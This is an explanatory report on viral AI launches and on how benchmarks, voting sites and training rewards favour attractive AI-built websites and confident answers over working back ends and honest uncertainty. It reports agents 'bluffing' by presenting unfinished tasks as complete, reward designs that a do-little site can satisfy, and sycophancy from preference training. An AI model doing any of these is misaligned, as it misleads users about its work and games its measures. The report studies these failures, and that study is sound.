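A launch that people share widely can bring a company more users than its computers can serve. The company may then take computing capacity and staff from other projects, and its rivals may change their own plans to catch up. Company statements and news reports from 2025 and 2026 describe several such cases, mostly with figures for sign-ups, active users and views. Sign-ups and active users measure engagement, and a view means only that a post appeared on someone's screen. Even these accounts rarely include how many people shared something.

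### The rush to ChatGPT's image generator

OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT on March 25, 2025. Users soon began posting photographs they had turned into drawings in the style of Studio Ghibli, a Japanese animation company. In *Building, launching, and scaling ChatGPT Images* (Orosz, 2025), two of OpenAI's engineering leaders describe what followed. The trend was especially strong in India, where the cricketer Sachin Tendulkar joined in and a government account posted Ghibli-style pictures of the prime minister.

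About 100 million new users signed up in the first week. According to OpenAI's *Introducing our latest image generation model in the API* (2025), more than 130 million people made over 700 million images that week, or about five each. On March 31, a million people signed up within an hour. ChatGPT had originally taken five days to reach its first million users, Altman noted in Morris's *Sam Altman says 1 million people signed up for ChatGPT* (2025). These figures measure engagement rather than sharing, but many people presumably learned of the feature from pictures others had posted, so sharing probably drove a good part of the growth.

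For the 2025 launch of ChatGPT's new image generator, OpenAI had prepared for growth similar to what followed DALL-E 3, its October 2023 image generator. It had planned to give free users access on the first day, but heavy demand from paying subscribers delayed their access by two days, and OpenAI then let them in gradually. *Sam Altman says ChatGPT’s viral image-generation AI is ‘melting’ OpenAI’s GPUs* (Nolan, 2025) reported on March 28 that use of the generator was temporarily limited. Over a few days and nights, engineers rebuilt the generator so that free users' requests could wait in a queue until GPUs, the chips that run AI models, became available. Others worked through the night to fix inefficient database queries or hurried to separate ChatGPT from systems it still shared with OpenAI's service for developers.

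The rush also set back other work. On April 1, Altman warned users to expect delayed releases and slow service, NDTV reported. In May he said OpenAI had borrowed computing capacity from research and slowed some features, according to Windows Central's *Sam Altman says ChatGPT's viral Ghibli effect*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave the same account in a December video quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy*, and called the decision "sacrificing the future for the present". Both executives were also arguing for more data centers, which gave them a reason to emphasize the shortage. But Altman gave his April warning during the rush, and it fits the limits users were already hitting.

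In late April, OpenAI began selling the same image model to developers at about $0.02 to $0.19 per square image, depending on quality. At those prices, the first week's images would have cost developers roughly $14 million to $133 million. OpenAI's own costs may have been quite different, but it was giving away a lot of computing.

This is strong evidence that virality led OpenAI to move resources. It isn't evidence that virality shaped how OpenAI trained the image model, since the model was already finished and the company hadn't foreseen the trend. Any effect on training would have to appear in later models.

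### Nano Banana and OpenAI's alarms

Despite that success, OpenAI gave new image models a lower priority for several months, according to reporting by The Information summarized in The Star's *Sam Altman’s cringe AI thirst trap says a lot about the* (2025). After Google released Nano Banana, an image generator and editor, in August 2025, OpenAI's leaders rushed to improve their own technology, and GPT-Image-1.5 came out on December 16. A rival's viral product apparently influenced OpenAI's choice of models to work on more than its own viral product did. The reporting doesn't show whether OpenAI also trained the new model to make pictures that people would be more likely to share.

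Google's Gemini had 450 million monthly users in July and 650 million in October, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Hits the Panic Button as Sam Altman Declares ‘Code Red’*. Nano Banana does not account for all of that 44% increase, but the timing worried OpenAI. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025), a repost of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the Gemini app briefly replaced ChatGPT at the top of the app store, and that OpenAI's executives declared a "code orange" in October and pushed staff to speed up ChatGPT's growth. OpenAI had used the same label that spring for its effort to deal with sycophancy.

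Turley told staff in October that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen", according to a New York Times passage quoted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. Nano Banana was only part of his concern, as he also worried about how users were responding to the safer ChatGPT. The accompanying growth goal counted daily users, so staff could have met it without producing anything that people shared.

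In December, after Gemini 3 had overtaken OpenAI's models at Arena, Altman sent a "code red" memo that asked, among other things, for better use of user signals. "You just don't let any competitor get oxygen," he has said, according to Fortune (2025). The memo delayed work on AI agents and advertising, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). Executives also overruled some employees who wanted more time to improve GPT-5.2 before its release. Releasing it sooner could have lowered its quality, although the Journal's article doesn't describe what the employees wanted to fix.

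The same article has better evidence about training, but it shows users' preferences, rather than virality, changing a model's behavior. ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on their choices. People who worked on the model said that early versions trained heavily this way improved little on the company's tests of science and reasoning. But one of them did far better than expected when OpenAI entered it anonymously at Arena. Engineers kept relying on users' choices in later updates, despite warnings from some staff that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

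Altman's promotion of GPT-Image-1.5 is one of the few cases with a count of shares. He posted a generated picture of himself as a shirtless firefighter above a December calendar. The post got more than four million views and over 1,000 reposts. Several people who reposted it pointed out that the calendar's dates were wrong for 2025. Mistakes can help a picture spread, so a company that trained on reposts might reward them unless it separated admiration from mockery.

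### Sora's rise and closure

OpenAI previewed its video generator Sora in February 2024 and released a new version with its own app on September 30, 2025 (OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025)). The company hoped to start a social network for sharing AI-made videos, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). Sharing was therefore an open business goal, but that doesn't mean OpenAI trained the model on which clips people shared.

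The Sora app reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, and it topped Apple's App Store within a week even though people needed an invitation. But by January, downloads had fallen 45%. *The Sudden Fall of OpenAI's Most Hyped Product Since ChatGPT* (Jin and Toonkel, 2026) cites Similarweb estimates that the number of users peaked at about a million and later dropped below 500,000. One of the article's sources said that Sora lost roughly $1 million a day. That is about $1 a day per user at the peak, and more than $2 after the drop if the losses stayed the same.

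OpenAI researchers could see on a dashboard how many chips each team had. Some were surprised by Sora's share, since video brought in little money and did nothing to improve the company's language models. Other employees thought a social app built around engagement would damage the company's reputation. When Altman declared the code red, he told staff to pause Sora and other side projects for eight weeks. OpenAI still announced a deal that month for Disney to license more than 200 characters and invest $1 billion.

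On March 24, 2026, OpenAI announced that it was closing Sora. Many Disney executives found out less than an hour beforehand, and Disney's investment never went through. OpenAI needed chips for coding and business products that would run on a new model, code-named Spud. It also canceled an imminent training run for a model that would have made videos inside ChatGPT. That cancellation is the clearest link in these cases between how a launch fared and model training, but it affected which model OpenAI trained, not which qualities it trained a model to have. Cost and weak demand led to that decision, after the excitement about Sora had faded.

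Web and app access to Sora ended on April 26, and OpenAI scheduled developers' access to end on September 24, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*. The research team moved to simulating the physical world for robotics, CNN reported. In October 2026, The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* described a possible return. OpenAI was negotiating with a startup that wants to turn Sora into a tool for professional filmmakers. The startup was founded by the film producer Jeffrey Katzenberg, Sora's former research head Bill Peebles and a former Dropbox finance chief. *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora* (杨, 2026) reported that the two sides had not agreed on terms and that it was unclear whether the startup would get the model itself.

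OpenAI kept ChatGPT's image generator, and its notice about Sora directs people to the generator. Businesses had found uses for it almost immediately, and within a month of the Ghibli craze, OpenAI was working with companies such as Canva, which was exploring design tools, and HubSpot, which wanted marketing images. OpenAI was only starting to test a version of Sora for companies like Disney when it shut Sora down.

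### The pull of business customers

Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications, told employees in March 2026 that the company was pausing all "side quests" to focus on coding and business users, according to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026). Axios gives several reasons for closing Sora, including its running costs, the risk of copyright claims and a possible stock market listing. Brockman gave a technical reason in Kantrowitz's interview *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, saying that OpenAI believed its text models were the better path to more capable AI.

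Competition for business customers was already one of OpenAI's concerns when it declared a code red in December. Anthropic had narrowly overtaken it among corporate clients, and Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, was winning over engineers because it could write programs with little supervision. OpenAI's executives hoped that GPT-5.2 would appeal especially to coding and business customers. Simo had also wanted the faster, more reliable ChatGPT that the code red called for, and had argued that users should discover the chatbot's existing features before the company built new ones.

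Paying customers give companies a financial reason to care about problems that a viral clip doesn't show. A shop owner who pays monthly for an AI-built website will eventually notice if it loses orders, as will other businesses that pay for the same tool, while someone who reposts a twenty-second video of the site has no reason to check. This pressure is strongest when failures are easy to notice and trace to the model. It is weaker when a fault stays hidden for years or when the person choosing the software doesn't have to maintain it.

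AI companies that sell to businesses also have reason to stage spectacular demonstrations. They compete for software developers' attention in much the same places as they compete for everyone else's, and some of the most widely seen demonstrations of 2026 were about code.

### How companies choose what to show

A company that makes its own launch video can run a prompt many times and publish the best result. A model that succeeds one time in ten will succeed at least once in 30 attempts about 96% of the time, and a viewer who sees only that success can't tell how often the model fails. Taking requests from the public limits this selection somewhat. When OpenAI previewed Sora in 2024, Altman asked people on X to suggest scenes. This made it harder to prepare prompts in advance, but he could still decide which requests to answer and which videos to post.

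Editing can mislead viewers even more. In December 2023, a Google video appeared to show Gemini watching a person's drawings and hand gestures and talking about them in real time. Google had actually given the model still images and written prompts, and shortened the delays and answers. Google disclosed the shortening in the video's description, but anyone who saw only a reposted clip would probably have missed it.

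If a company paid online creators or gave them early access, it would also be choosing who posts first. Their posts may still be honest and useful, but they are weaker evidence of spontaneous enthusiasm than the Ghibli pictures. A company that judged a model by how widely these posts spread could end up measuring its own publicity.

### Cursor's browser

On January 14, 2026, Cursor, a startup that makes an AI coding tool, published an account of an experiment in which large numbers of AI agents tried to build a web browser from scratch. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, posted on X that the agents had built a browser that "kind of works" after a week without human help. Goldman (2026), in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, describes the post as viral and reports that it got more than 6 million views, though that figure doesn't show how many people shared it.

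Cursor's blog post, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, was more careful. It presented the project as a way to learn how far autonomous coding agents can go, and described hundreds of them writing over a million lines of code. It included a video and a link to the code, but it never stated that the browser worked and gave no instructions for running it. Readers could easily have assumed that the browser worked because of the video and a remark about how difficult browsers are to build.

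Two days later, in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, the pseudonymous developer embedding-shapes (2026) reported that trying to build the published code into a running program failed with 34 errors. None of the last 100 saved versions built cleanly either, and the project's automatic checks were failing. The developer acknowledged that the blog post never explicitly claimed success, but objected that it gave that impression, and suggested that a fair minimum would be a browser that builds and can display a simple page.

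Cursor soon met that standard. On January 19, Willison (2026) reported in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the project now had build instructions, and that he got a working browser window by following them. Google's home page looked mostly right, except for badly styled buttons and a huge plus sign near one of them. Willison's own site was readable but showed the same closing quotation mark several times. He had predicted that someone would build a browser mostly with AI by 2029, and now thought his prediction might have been three years off.

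Wilson Lin, the engineer behind the project, explained the failed builds in an interview, *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026). At peak, about 2,000 agents were working at once and saving thousands of changes an hour. Requiring every change to build would have slowed them all down, so Lin let them make small errors that other agents usually fixed soon afterward. At that pace, 100 of the project's nearly 30,000 saved versions could cover just a few minutes of work. The outside test therefore doesn't show that the browser had never run, but it does show that Cursor published a version other people couldn't use, which nobody could have learned from the video.

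The agents' own feedback was also partly visual. In the earlier stages, they compared screenshots of the pages they had drawn with correct examples. They also relied on the official web standards and the programming language's strict checks. But much was still missing from the browser at the end of January. JavaScript, the language that makes most web pages interactive, was off because one agent had disabled it while others built support for it. The agents had also used an existing library for page layout, which fits poorly with building a browser from scratch.

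Lin said that the browser was never meant to be a product. He wanted to study how agents coordinate, and he chose a browser because it is a large, well-specified task on which progress is easy to see. The experiment succeeded as a study of coordination. The agents divided up the work with few conflicts and produced a program that could display Wikipedia and CNN, though a little slowly. One of Cursor's engineers told Goldman that he wouldn't replace Chrome with it, but that earlier models could not have done as well.

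Public attention seems to have improved the code behind this project. Strangers tried to build it because so many people were talking about the project, and within days Cursor had provided a version that worked. They could make this check because Cursor had published the code, which buyers of a closed product would not have had. The project also used existing models, so it is not evidence of whether the response to the post changed how anyone trained a new one.

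*One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026) describes how the critic, embedding-shapes, then tried to build a browser too, directing a single AI agent for three days. The resulting program displayed Willison's site with one image missing and everything else in the right place.

| | Cursor's FastRender | One-agent browser |
|---|---|---|
| Agents working at once | About 2,000 at the peak | 1 |
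| Human direction | None during a run | A developer throughout |
| Time | About three weeks, with runs of up to a week | Three days |
| Code in the Rust language | About 1.6 million lines | 20,000 lines |
| Outside Rust libraries | Several | None |

The comparison isn't quite fair to Cursor, which was testing whether agents could work without a person and had started on a much larger set of browser features. The smaller project also had an experienced developer making decisions. Still, it produced a similar-looking web page with about one eightieth of the code. Willison had thought such a result would require a sophisticated system of many agents, but the smaller project changed his mind. Nobody could have told from screenshots of the two browsers whether Cursor needed thousands of agents, because both showed a mostly correct page.

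## Attractive interfaces and untested back ends

Visitors who compare AI-built websites at Arena can click on them, unlike people who watched the video of Cursor's browser. In a minute, they can judge the layout and animation and try a few buttons, but they can't find out whether a site saves its data, keeps customers' records private or still works when many people use it at once.

### One shop, two checks

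The polished online shop that never saves an order to a server could easily win such a comparison. When a voter clicks "Buy", code in the browser makes up an order number and displays a thank-you message. The page may also keep a copy of the order in the browser's storage, so it is still there after a reload.

The voter's choice is reasonable given what they can learn from a minute of clicking. A plainer shop that did store the order would have shown the same confirmation, so the only difference the voter can see is that one looks better.

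A software tester with an hour and access to the server would check different things:

| Quality | What the voter sees | What the tester does |
|---|---|---|
| Saved data | A confirmation with an order number | Looks for the order in the database, restarts the server and looks again |
| Access control | A login form | Signs in as one customer and requests another customer's order |
| Simultaneous users | A basket that works for one person | Has two customers buy the last mug at the same moment |
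| Error handling | An order that goes through | Cuts the connection halfway through a payment |
| Maintainability | Nothing | Adds a discount code and checks what else breaks |

The glossy shop fails the first test immediately, but even a patient user could miss other faults. A login form looks the same whether or not the server checks who is requesting an order, and the owner may not discover the problem until a stranger downloads the customer list.

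### How people vote on generated websites

LMArena's *WebDev Arena* describes the site's first contest for web applications. A visitor typed a request, such as "Build a simple chess game", and tried applications written by two models before voting. Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* notes that voters also saw applications with errors. A model that produced a blank page would therefore probably lose. Ties were less common than in Arena's chatbot battles (26% compared with 35%), but in a much larger share of them, the visitor voted that both answers were bad. Arena linked these votes to code that would not run or that called nonexistent libraries.

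The current version, Code Arena, scores models on whether an application does what it should, is clear and responsive, and matches the request. It can also build databases and back ends if the prompt calls for them, according to Arena. A voter could therefore test a shop's back end by placing an order on a laptop and looking for it on a phone, but few people would think to do this unless they planned to use the shop.

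Design Arena, a separate site, puts more emphasis on taste. Under its *Methodology*, a visitor enters one prompt and four anonymous models answer it. The visitor chooses between A and B, then between C and D. The visitor next compares the two winners, then the two losers, and a fifth comparison settles the remaining order. The site counts each choice as a vote and converts the votes to ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, as Arena does. The five votes are not independent, because a visitor's taste, such as a liking for dark backgrounds, can affect all of them.

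Both sites measure preference, but neither records how often people share an application. A missing back end affects the results only if a voter notices it.

### Looks and usability in 6,273 applications

*WebCraftBench* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measured looks and usability separately. The researchers had 17 models build an application for each of 369 real requests from an internal copy of Code Arena at the Chinese company Tencent. Half of the requests were about 105 characters or shorter, so the models had to fill in many details.

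An AI agent then tested every application in a browser, taking up to 100 actions. Software recorded which parts of the application's code had run. If three actions in a row reached no new code, a second model suggested what to try next. Three scores came out of this:

- Looks, from up to five screenshots.
- Usability, from the record of what happened when the agent clicked, typed and made mistakes.
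- Requirements, from 5,088 yes-or-no criteria, about 14 per request.

Claude Opus 4.8 tested and judged the applications, although it was also one of the 17 models compared, and Tencent had two of its own models among them. When Liu and colleagues replaced the judge with Gemini 3.7 Flash, no model moved more than two places, but the average usability score rose from 60 to 76. The scores are therefore useful for comparing models but are a poor measure of an application's absolute quality.

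GPT-5.6-Sol ranked first for looks by a wide margin and sixth for usability, though its usability score of 64.7 was close to the second-best score of 66.0. Claude Opus 5 clearly led in usability with 69.6. MiniMax-M3 had a more serious mismatch, with nearly average looks and the lowest usability.

Average looks and average usability had a correlation of 0.85 across the 17 models, but the correlation across individual applications was only 0.36. An application's score combines its model's usual level with whatever went right or wrong that time. If applications from the same model typically differ by 15 points, averaging 369 of them reduces this variation to 15/√369, or about 0.8 points. The averages therefore mostly reflect the model's general ability, and able models tend to do well at both. A single application keeps all of its variation, so its front page can look good in a screenshot even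 if its checkout crashes.

A correlation can be hard to interpret as advice, so it helps to ask how often the better-looking of two options is also the more usable one. For the models, the published scores give the answer directly. For applications, it follows from the correlation r if the scores are jointly normal:

P(better-looking one is more usable) = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

| Choosing between | How often the better-looking one is more usable |
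|---|---|
| Two of the 17 models | 85% (115 of 136 pairs) |
| Two of the eight best-looking models | 57% (16 of 28 pairs) |
| Two individual applications | About 62% |

Looks are therefore a good way to tell a strong model from a weak one, but they hardly help in choosing among the leading models, several of which have almost equal usability scores. Looks were also a poor guide in the calculation with ten candidates once the candidates had similar overall skill. Anyone deciding whether to trust a particular shop learns little from its appearance. The true correlation may be somewhat stronger than the measured 0.36, because errors in the AI judge's ratings of single applications would lower the measured value.

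Liu and colleagues also compared their scores with 197 human votes that other annotators had reviewed and corrected. The application with the higher overall score won 85% of the time. Among the 50 pairs with the largest differences in score, the lower-scoring application won only once. It was a polished game that crashed when play began, and it beat a plainer Sudoku that worked.

One case in 50 suggests that voters seldom choose a broken application over one that is much better overall. But looks make up a third of the overall score, so the high agreement doesn't show how much voters cared about function. Every task was also front-end only, so the shop with no database could have scored well on all three measures.

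### Tests that reach the back end

*FullStack-Agent* (2026) points out that earlier tests of generated websites can pass a site that displays the right effects but has no real back end. In these tests, which include WebGen-Bench (101 website requests and 647 test cases), an AI agent carries out actions in a browser and checks the visible result. The paper introduces FullStack-Bench to catch such cases.

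He, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Vision2Web*, give models pictures of a real website to reproduce. The test has 100 static pages, 66 interactive front ends and 27 full-stack sites, which come with a written list of requirements and an average of 28 functional checks each. The visual score measures how closely a page matches the pictures, so an attractive page with a different layout would do badly. The functional score is the percentage of checks passed. These are some of the results with OpenHands, a program that lets models write and run code:

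| Model | Static pages, visual | Full-stack sites, visual | Full-stack sites, functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55.8 | 11.7 | 22.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 53.4 | 38.4 | 57.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.1 | 15.7 | 23.9 |
| GPT-5 | 44.7 | 18.3 | 49.7 |

Screenshots of a single page would have been a poor basis for choosing among these four models to build a complete site. Gemini 3 Pro was the best at copying a single page but passed fewer than half as many full-stack checks as Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5 was the weakest of the four on static pages but the second-best at making a complete site work.

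Models failed most often on features that are hard to see in a clip. Claude Opus 4.5 passed 66% of the checks on navigation, but only 44% of those on creating, reading, changing and deleting records, and 33% of those on handling files. It did better on login and permissions, at 62%. In a study by He and colleagues, the stronger models usually produced a largely complete project but failed in the connections between its parts, for example by saving only some of the data.

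Pan, Shen and colleagues (2026) explain in *State-Aware Generation of Deployable Websites from Visual Prototypes and Requirements* how such a fault can arise in an online shop. A model draws the product list and the page for each product correctly but does not link them. Screenshots of the pages look right, but clicking on a product does nothing.

Pan and colleagues measured how common this is on Vision2Web's full-stack tasks, using Claude Code with five different models, none of them among the strongest available in late 2026. In 31% of the checks, the testing agent could find and use the first button or field it needed, but 69% of those checks still failed later. Pan and colleagues reduced this failure rate to 44% with software that records which button should lead to which page, and visual scores also rose in their tests.

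The functional checks in Vision2Web cover part of the back end. As Pan and colleagues describe them, the agent can reload a page and examine the server's responses, which would expose many sites that appear to save an order but don't. The agent doesn't read the code or attack the site, so a shop could pass every check and still let customers read each other's orders.

*BaxBench* (2025) has models write 392 back ends with no visible interface, runs functional tests on them, and then tries to break in with real attacks. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o1, wrote correct code for 60% of the tasks. On average across models, the attacks succeeded against more than half of the programs that had passed the functional tests. If o1's working programs failed at that average rate, fewer than 30% of all its programs would both work and withstand the attacks.

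Even that figure is optimistic, because a program that withstands the test's attacks may still be insecure. The results also date from early 2025, and models have improved greatly since then. *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025) makes it easier to keep such a test current by having AI models write new tasks, functional tests and attacks. It more than doubled the number of scenarios and compared its tests with those that experts had written for BaxBench.

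The measures differ in how much of the glossy shop's problem they could detect:

| Measure | What it records | Coverage of the back end |
|---|---|---|
| Votes at Arena and Design Arena | People's preferences after looking and clicking | Only faults a voter notices |
| WebCraftBench | AI ratings of screenshots and browser behavior | None |
| WebGen-Bench | Visible results of actions in a browser | Only visible effects |
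| Vision2Web, full-stack tasks | Match to a design, and results of multi-step checks | Partial |
| BaxBench | Functional tests and attacks | Direct, with no score for looks |

None of them counts how often people share an application.

### What training rewards

A company that wants models to build better websites has to decide what to reward. Jiang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *WebGen-R1*, trained a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family to build websites with several pages. They judged that sending an AI agent to click through every site during training would cost too much. They used a cheaper reward instead:

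reward = looks (0 to 5) + 0.1 × no errors (0 or 1) + 0.1 × reasoning format (0 or 1)

A site received no reward if it failed basic checks of its files or could not be built. For other sites, the first term of the reward was GPT-4o's rating of how the site looked in screenshots. The second term rewarded a site that produced no error messages, and the third rewarded the model for putting its plan between the required markers before writing code. Producing no error messages added as much reward as a tenth-of-a-point improvement in the looks rating. The second term is also a weak measure of function, since a "Buy" button with no code behind it produces no error.

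Before this reinforcement learning, the model learned to imitate 600 websites that GPT-4.1 had written. Jiang and colleagues tested each stage on WebGen-Bench:

| Version | Functional success | Looks (0 to 5) | Sites that displayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.6% | 2.73 | 31% |
| Imitation only | 20.1% | 3.24 | 31% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 18.2% | 3.06 | 27% |
| Both | 29.2% | 3.94 | 96% |

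The sites' appearance and function both improved, so rewarding appearance did not make them work less well than before. Imitation training produced about two thirds of the gain in functional success, while the reinforcement learning that followed produced more than half of the gain in appearance. Reinforcement learning also tripled the share of sites that displayed at all, but it raised functional success by less than half. Many of the newly visible sites probably looked finished but didn't do everything the user had asked.

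The fully trained model had the highest looks score of the 16 models compared, slightly ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 3.90. Claude's functional success rate was 57.7%, almost twice the small model's. The small model had an advantage on looks because GPT-4o judged both the training and the test, so the model may have learned GPT-4o's tastes. Three experienced developers also rated 101 of the websites, and their ratings correlated with the reward at 0.76, which suggests that the reward captured a good deal of what people value.

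Jiang and colleagues also varied the weights on the two smaller rewards, for error-free sites and for reasoning format, using 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 1. The best overall result came from 0.1 for each, so neither removing the reward for error-free sites nor making it much larger helped. Functional success tended to fall when that reward's weight was high and the weight on reasoning format was low, possibly because the safest way to avoid errors is to build a site that does very little. Jiang and colleagues warn that rewarding looks alone may leave a site's logic too loosely controlled. They kept the looks reward in every version, so the experiment can't show what a model would have learned from function alone.

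A reward that uses more computation can check more of an application. Dou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *WebCoder*, trained a model with a separate program that built and ran each finished application and scored it against a list of visual, content, functional and interaction requirements. On Vision2Web's interactive front ends, the visual score rose from 36.4 to 57.7 and the functional score from 45.7 to 67.1. The share of tasks in which the model delivered a working site rose from 48.5% to 80.3%. Since undelivered sites score zero, this alone could account for the gain in both scores. Users would certainly notice that more sites run, but that isn't evidence of better work on the parts they can't see.

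Attention to looks doesn't always take effort away from function. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *WebViSE*, gave seven models written design guidance drawn from 850 existing websites. Six of them then scored higher on WebGen-Bench's functional tests, by up to 5 percentage points, and the seventh lost about 3. The six improvements are evidence against the simplest model of divided effort, in which any gain in looks comes at the expense of something else. However, some of the guidance concerned interaction as well as appearance, which may explain why function improved. The guidance also had to suit the task. When Claude Opus 5 received randomly chosen design advice, its functional score fell from 56.8% to 50.7%.

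### Measuring finished work in Agent Mode

Arena's Agent Mode, in which a model uses tools to carry out a longer task, comes closer to measuring whether the work was useful. Visitors have used it to build a movie-watchlist application and a live sports schedule. In one week, Arena counted 160,480 tasks, of which 17.5% involved writing code. Arena assigns the main model at random for each session, so differences in results are unlikely to come from different users choosing different models.

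The leaderboard began with five signals:

- Whether the user finally clicked approve or disapprove for the task.
- Whether the user's messages contained more praise than complaints.
- Whether the user accepted the agent's attempts at a correction.
- How quickly the agent recovered after a command failed.
- Whether the agent tried to use a tool that doesn't exist.

Arena calculates each model's advantage over an average model on each signal, then averages the results. In a later ranking, Claude Opus 5.5 led with a net improvement of 20.35%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 15.15%. Arena revised the signals and their definitions in November 2026.

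These signals are better evidence of function than a quick vote. A person who has spent an hour on a shop and intends to open it will probably try more than one button, and will complain if the basket loses its contents. The last two signals don't depend on the user's opinion, but the first three do, and "confirmed success" means only that the user approved. The owner of the glossy shop could approve, praise and download it before any real customer had placed an order.

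Arena has seen this problem in its records. Agents usually handle every part of a request, but sometimes they leave a part unfinished and present the whole as complete, which Arena calls "bluffing". It describes this as rarer than openly incomplete work but more consequential. It would help to also ask users a month later whether they still use what they built, because many of the hidden faults would have appeared by then.

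### Whether function is keeping up with looks

If the pursuit of attractive output were making websites work less well, newer models should score lower on function than older ones. WebCraftBench includes older and newer models from six families, and the newer model did better on both looks and usability in every one. The gains below are in standard deviations among the 17 models, which puts the two scores on a common scale:

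| Older and newer model | Gain in looks | Gain in usability | Functional requirements met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 and 5 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 93.0% → 96.7% |
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6-Sol | 1.5 | 0.6 | 94.6% → 95.4% |
| Qwen3.7-Max and Qwen3.8-Max | 1.8 | 2.1 | 91.8% → 96.5% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code and K3 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 90.6% → 96.9% |
| GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 92.1% → 92.5% |
| Hy3 and Hy4 preview | 1.2 | 1.6 | 91.9% → 96.3% |

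Usability improved faster than looks in three model families, more slowly in two, and at about the same rate in one. OpenAI's models fit the idea that looks are improving faster than usability, but Anthropic's do not. The table can't show why, because the companies changed many things between versions.

Vision2Web gives a less favorable picture of Anthropic's progress. On interactive front ends, Claude Opus 4.5 had a visual score of about 46 and a functional score of 64 or 67, depending on the software it worked with. Dou and colleagues later measured Claude Opus 4.8 at 59 and 66. Its pages matched the designs much better but worked about as well as before. Different teams ran these tests, so small differences between their results mean little, but a 13-point visual gain with almost no functional change is harder to dismiss.

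How far function still lags behind appearance also depends on the test. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, Claude Opus 5 scored 57% on WebGen-Bench's functional tests without design guidance. On Cookie-Bench, it scored 98 out of 100 for functionality and 95 for looks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a much older model, had reached 58% on WebGen-Bench in Jiang and colleagues' tests. The two teams used different scoring rules, and Sun and colleagues gave half credit for partial success, so the similar WebGen-Bench scores don't show a lack of progress.

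Visible function is mostly improving, though in some cases more slowly than appearance. There is much less evidence about back ends. WebCraftBench leaves them out, and BaxBench's published results cover models that companies have long since replaced. Running BaxBench's attacks on back ends written by several generations of one company's models would show whether security has improved along with the appearance of the interfaces.

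## Confident answers and honest uncertainty

Someone who asks a chatbot when a local bridge opened sees a date, but not how likely it is to be right. Readers can look the date up if the answer includes a warning that it may be wrong, but they may simply repeat a guess presented as fact. The evidence on this problem concerns trust, preference and accuracy, and does not include how often people share answers.

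### Ten answers at 90% confidence

Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Suppose a model answers ten questions, each with a stated confidence of 90%, and gets six right. A calibrated model would get about nine right, so this one is overconfident by 30 percentage points. Bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because a model that was right 90% of the time would get six or fewer out of ten only about 1% of the time.

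Even a calibrated model's confidence isn't useful unless it is higher when the model is right than when it is wrong, a property known as discrimination. If the model had said 60% each time, its confidence would have matched its results, but the user still wouldn't know which four answers to check.

A common score captures both qualities. It counts a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, subtracts the stated confidence, squares the difference and averages the results. Lower scores are better:

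| Confidence stated for the same ten answers | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| 90% for all ten | 0.33 |
| 60% for all ten | 0.24 |
| 80% for five (four right), 40% for five (two right) | 0.20 |

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports that calibration is improving in recent models while discrimination stagnates. Agents may be getting better at estimating how often they fail, but not at recognizing which tasks they failed. The lack of progress on discrimination matters more to someone who has just received an online shop built by an agent, because they need to know whether that particular shop works.

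### How an honest answer loses a vote

Suppose an Arena visitor asks when a bridge was built. One model answers "1874", a guess with a 30% chance of being right. The other says that it doesn't know and suggests the county archive. The second answer is better for anyone who plans to use the date, but the visitor probably doesn't know the date and so can't tell that the first answer is a guess.

A simple model shows what happens next. Let p be the chance that the guess is right and c the share of voters who check it. Those voters choose the guess if it is right and the honest answer if it is wrong. Of the voters who don't check, a share q prefers the confident answer. Then

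guess's expected share of the vote = c × p + (1 − c) × q

If one voter in ten checks and 80% of the others like a definite answer, the guess gets 75% of the vote. The next table shows how likely a guess must be to be right before it can expect a majority:

| Share of voters who check | Others have no taste for confidence (q = 50%) | Mild taste (q = 60%) | Strong taste (q = 80%) |
|---|---|---|---|
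| 10% | 50% | Any guess wins | Any guess wins |
| 30% | 50% | 27% | Any guess wins |
| 60% | 50% | 43% | 30% |

When few people check answers, even a mild preference for confidence among voters means that a guess will win more votes than an admission of uncertainty, however unlikely the guess is to be right. Without that preference, a vote would be a reasonable test of honesty, because a guess would win only when it was more likely right than wrong.

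### Hedges and trust

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how an answer's wording affects whether people rely on it. People relied on answers that began "I am certain it's" 96% of the time, compared with 64% for "I believe it's" and 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's". Most of the percentages are multiples of four, so there were probably about 25 judgments for each phrase. That is too few to rank similar phrases, but the difference between certainty and doubt is far too large to be chance.

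Length can have a similar effect. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the answers were no more accurate.

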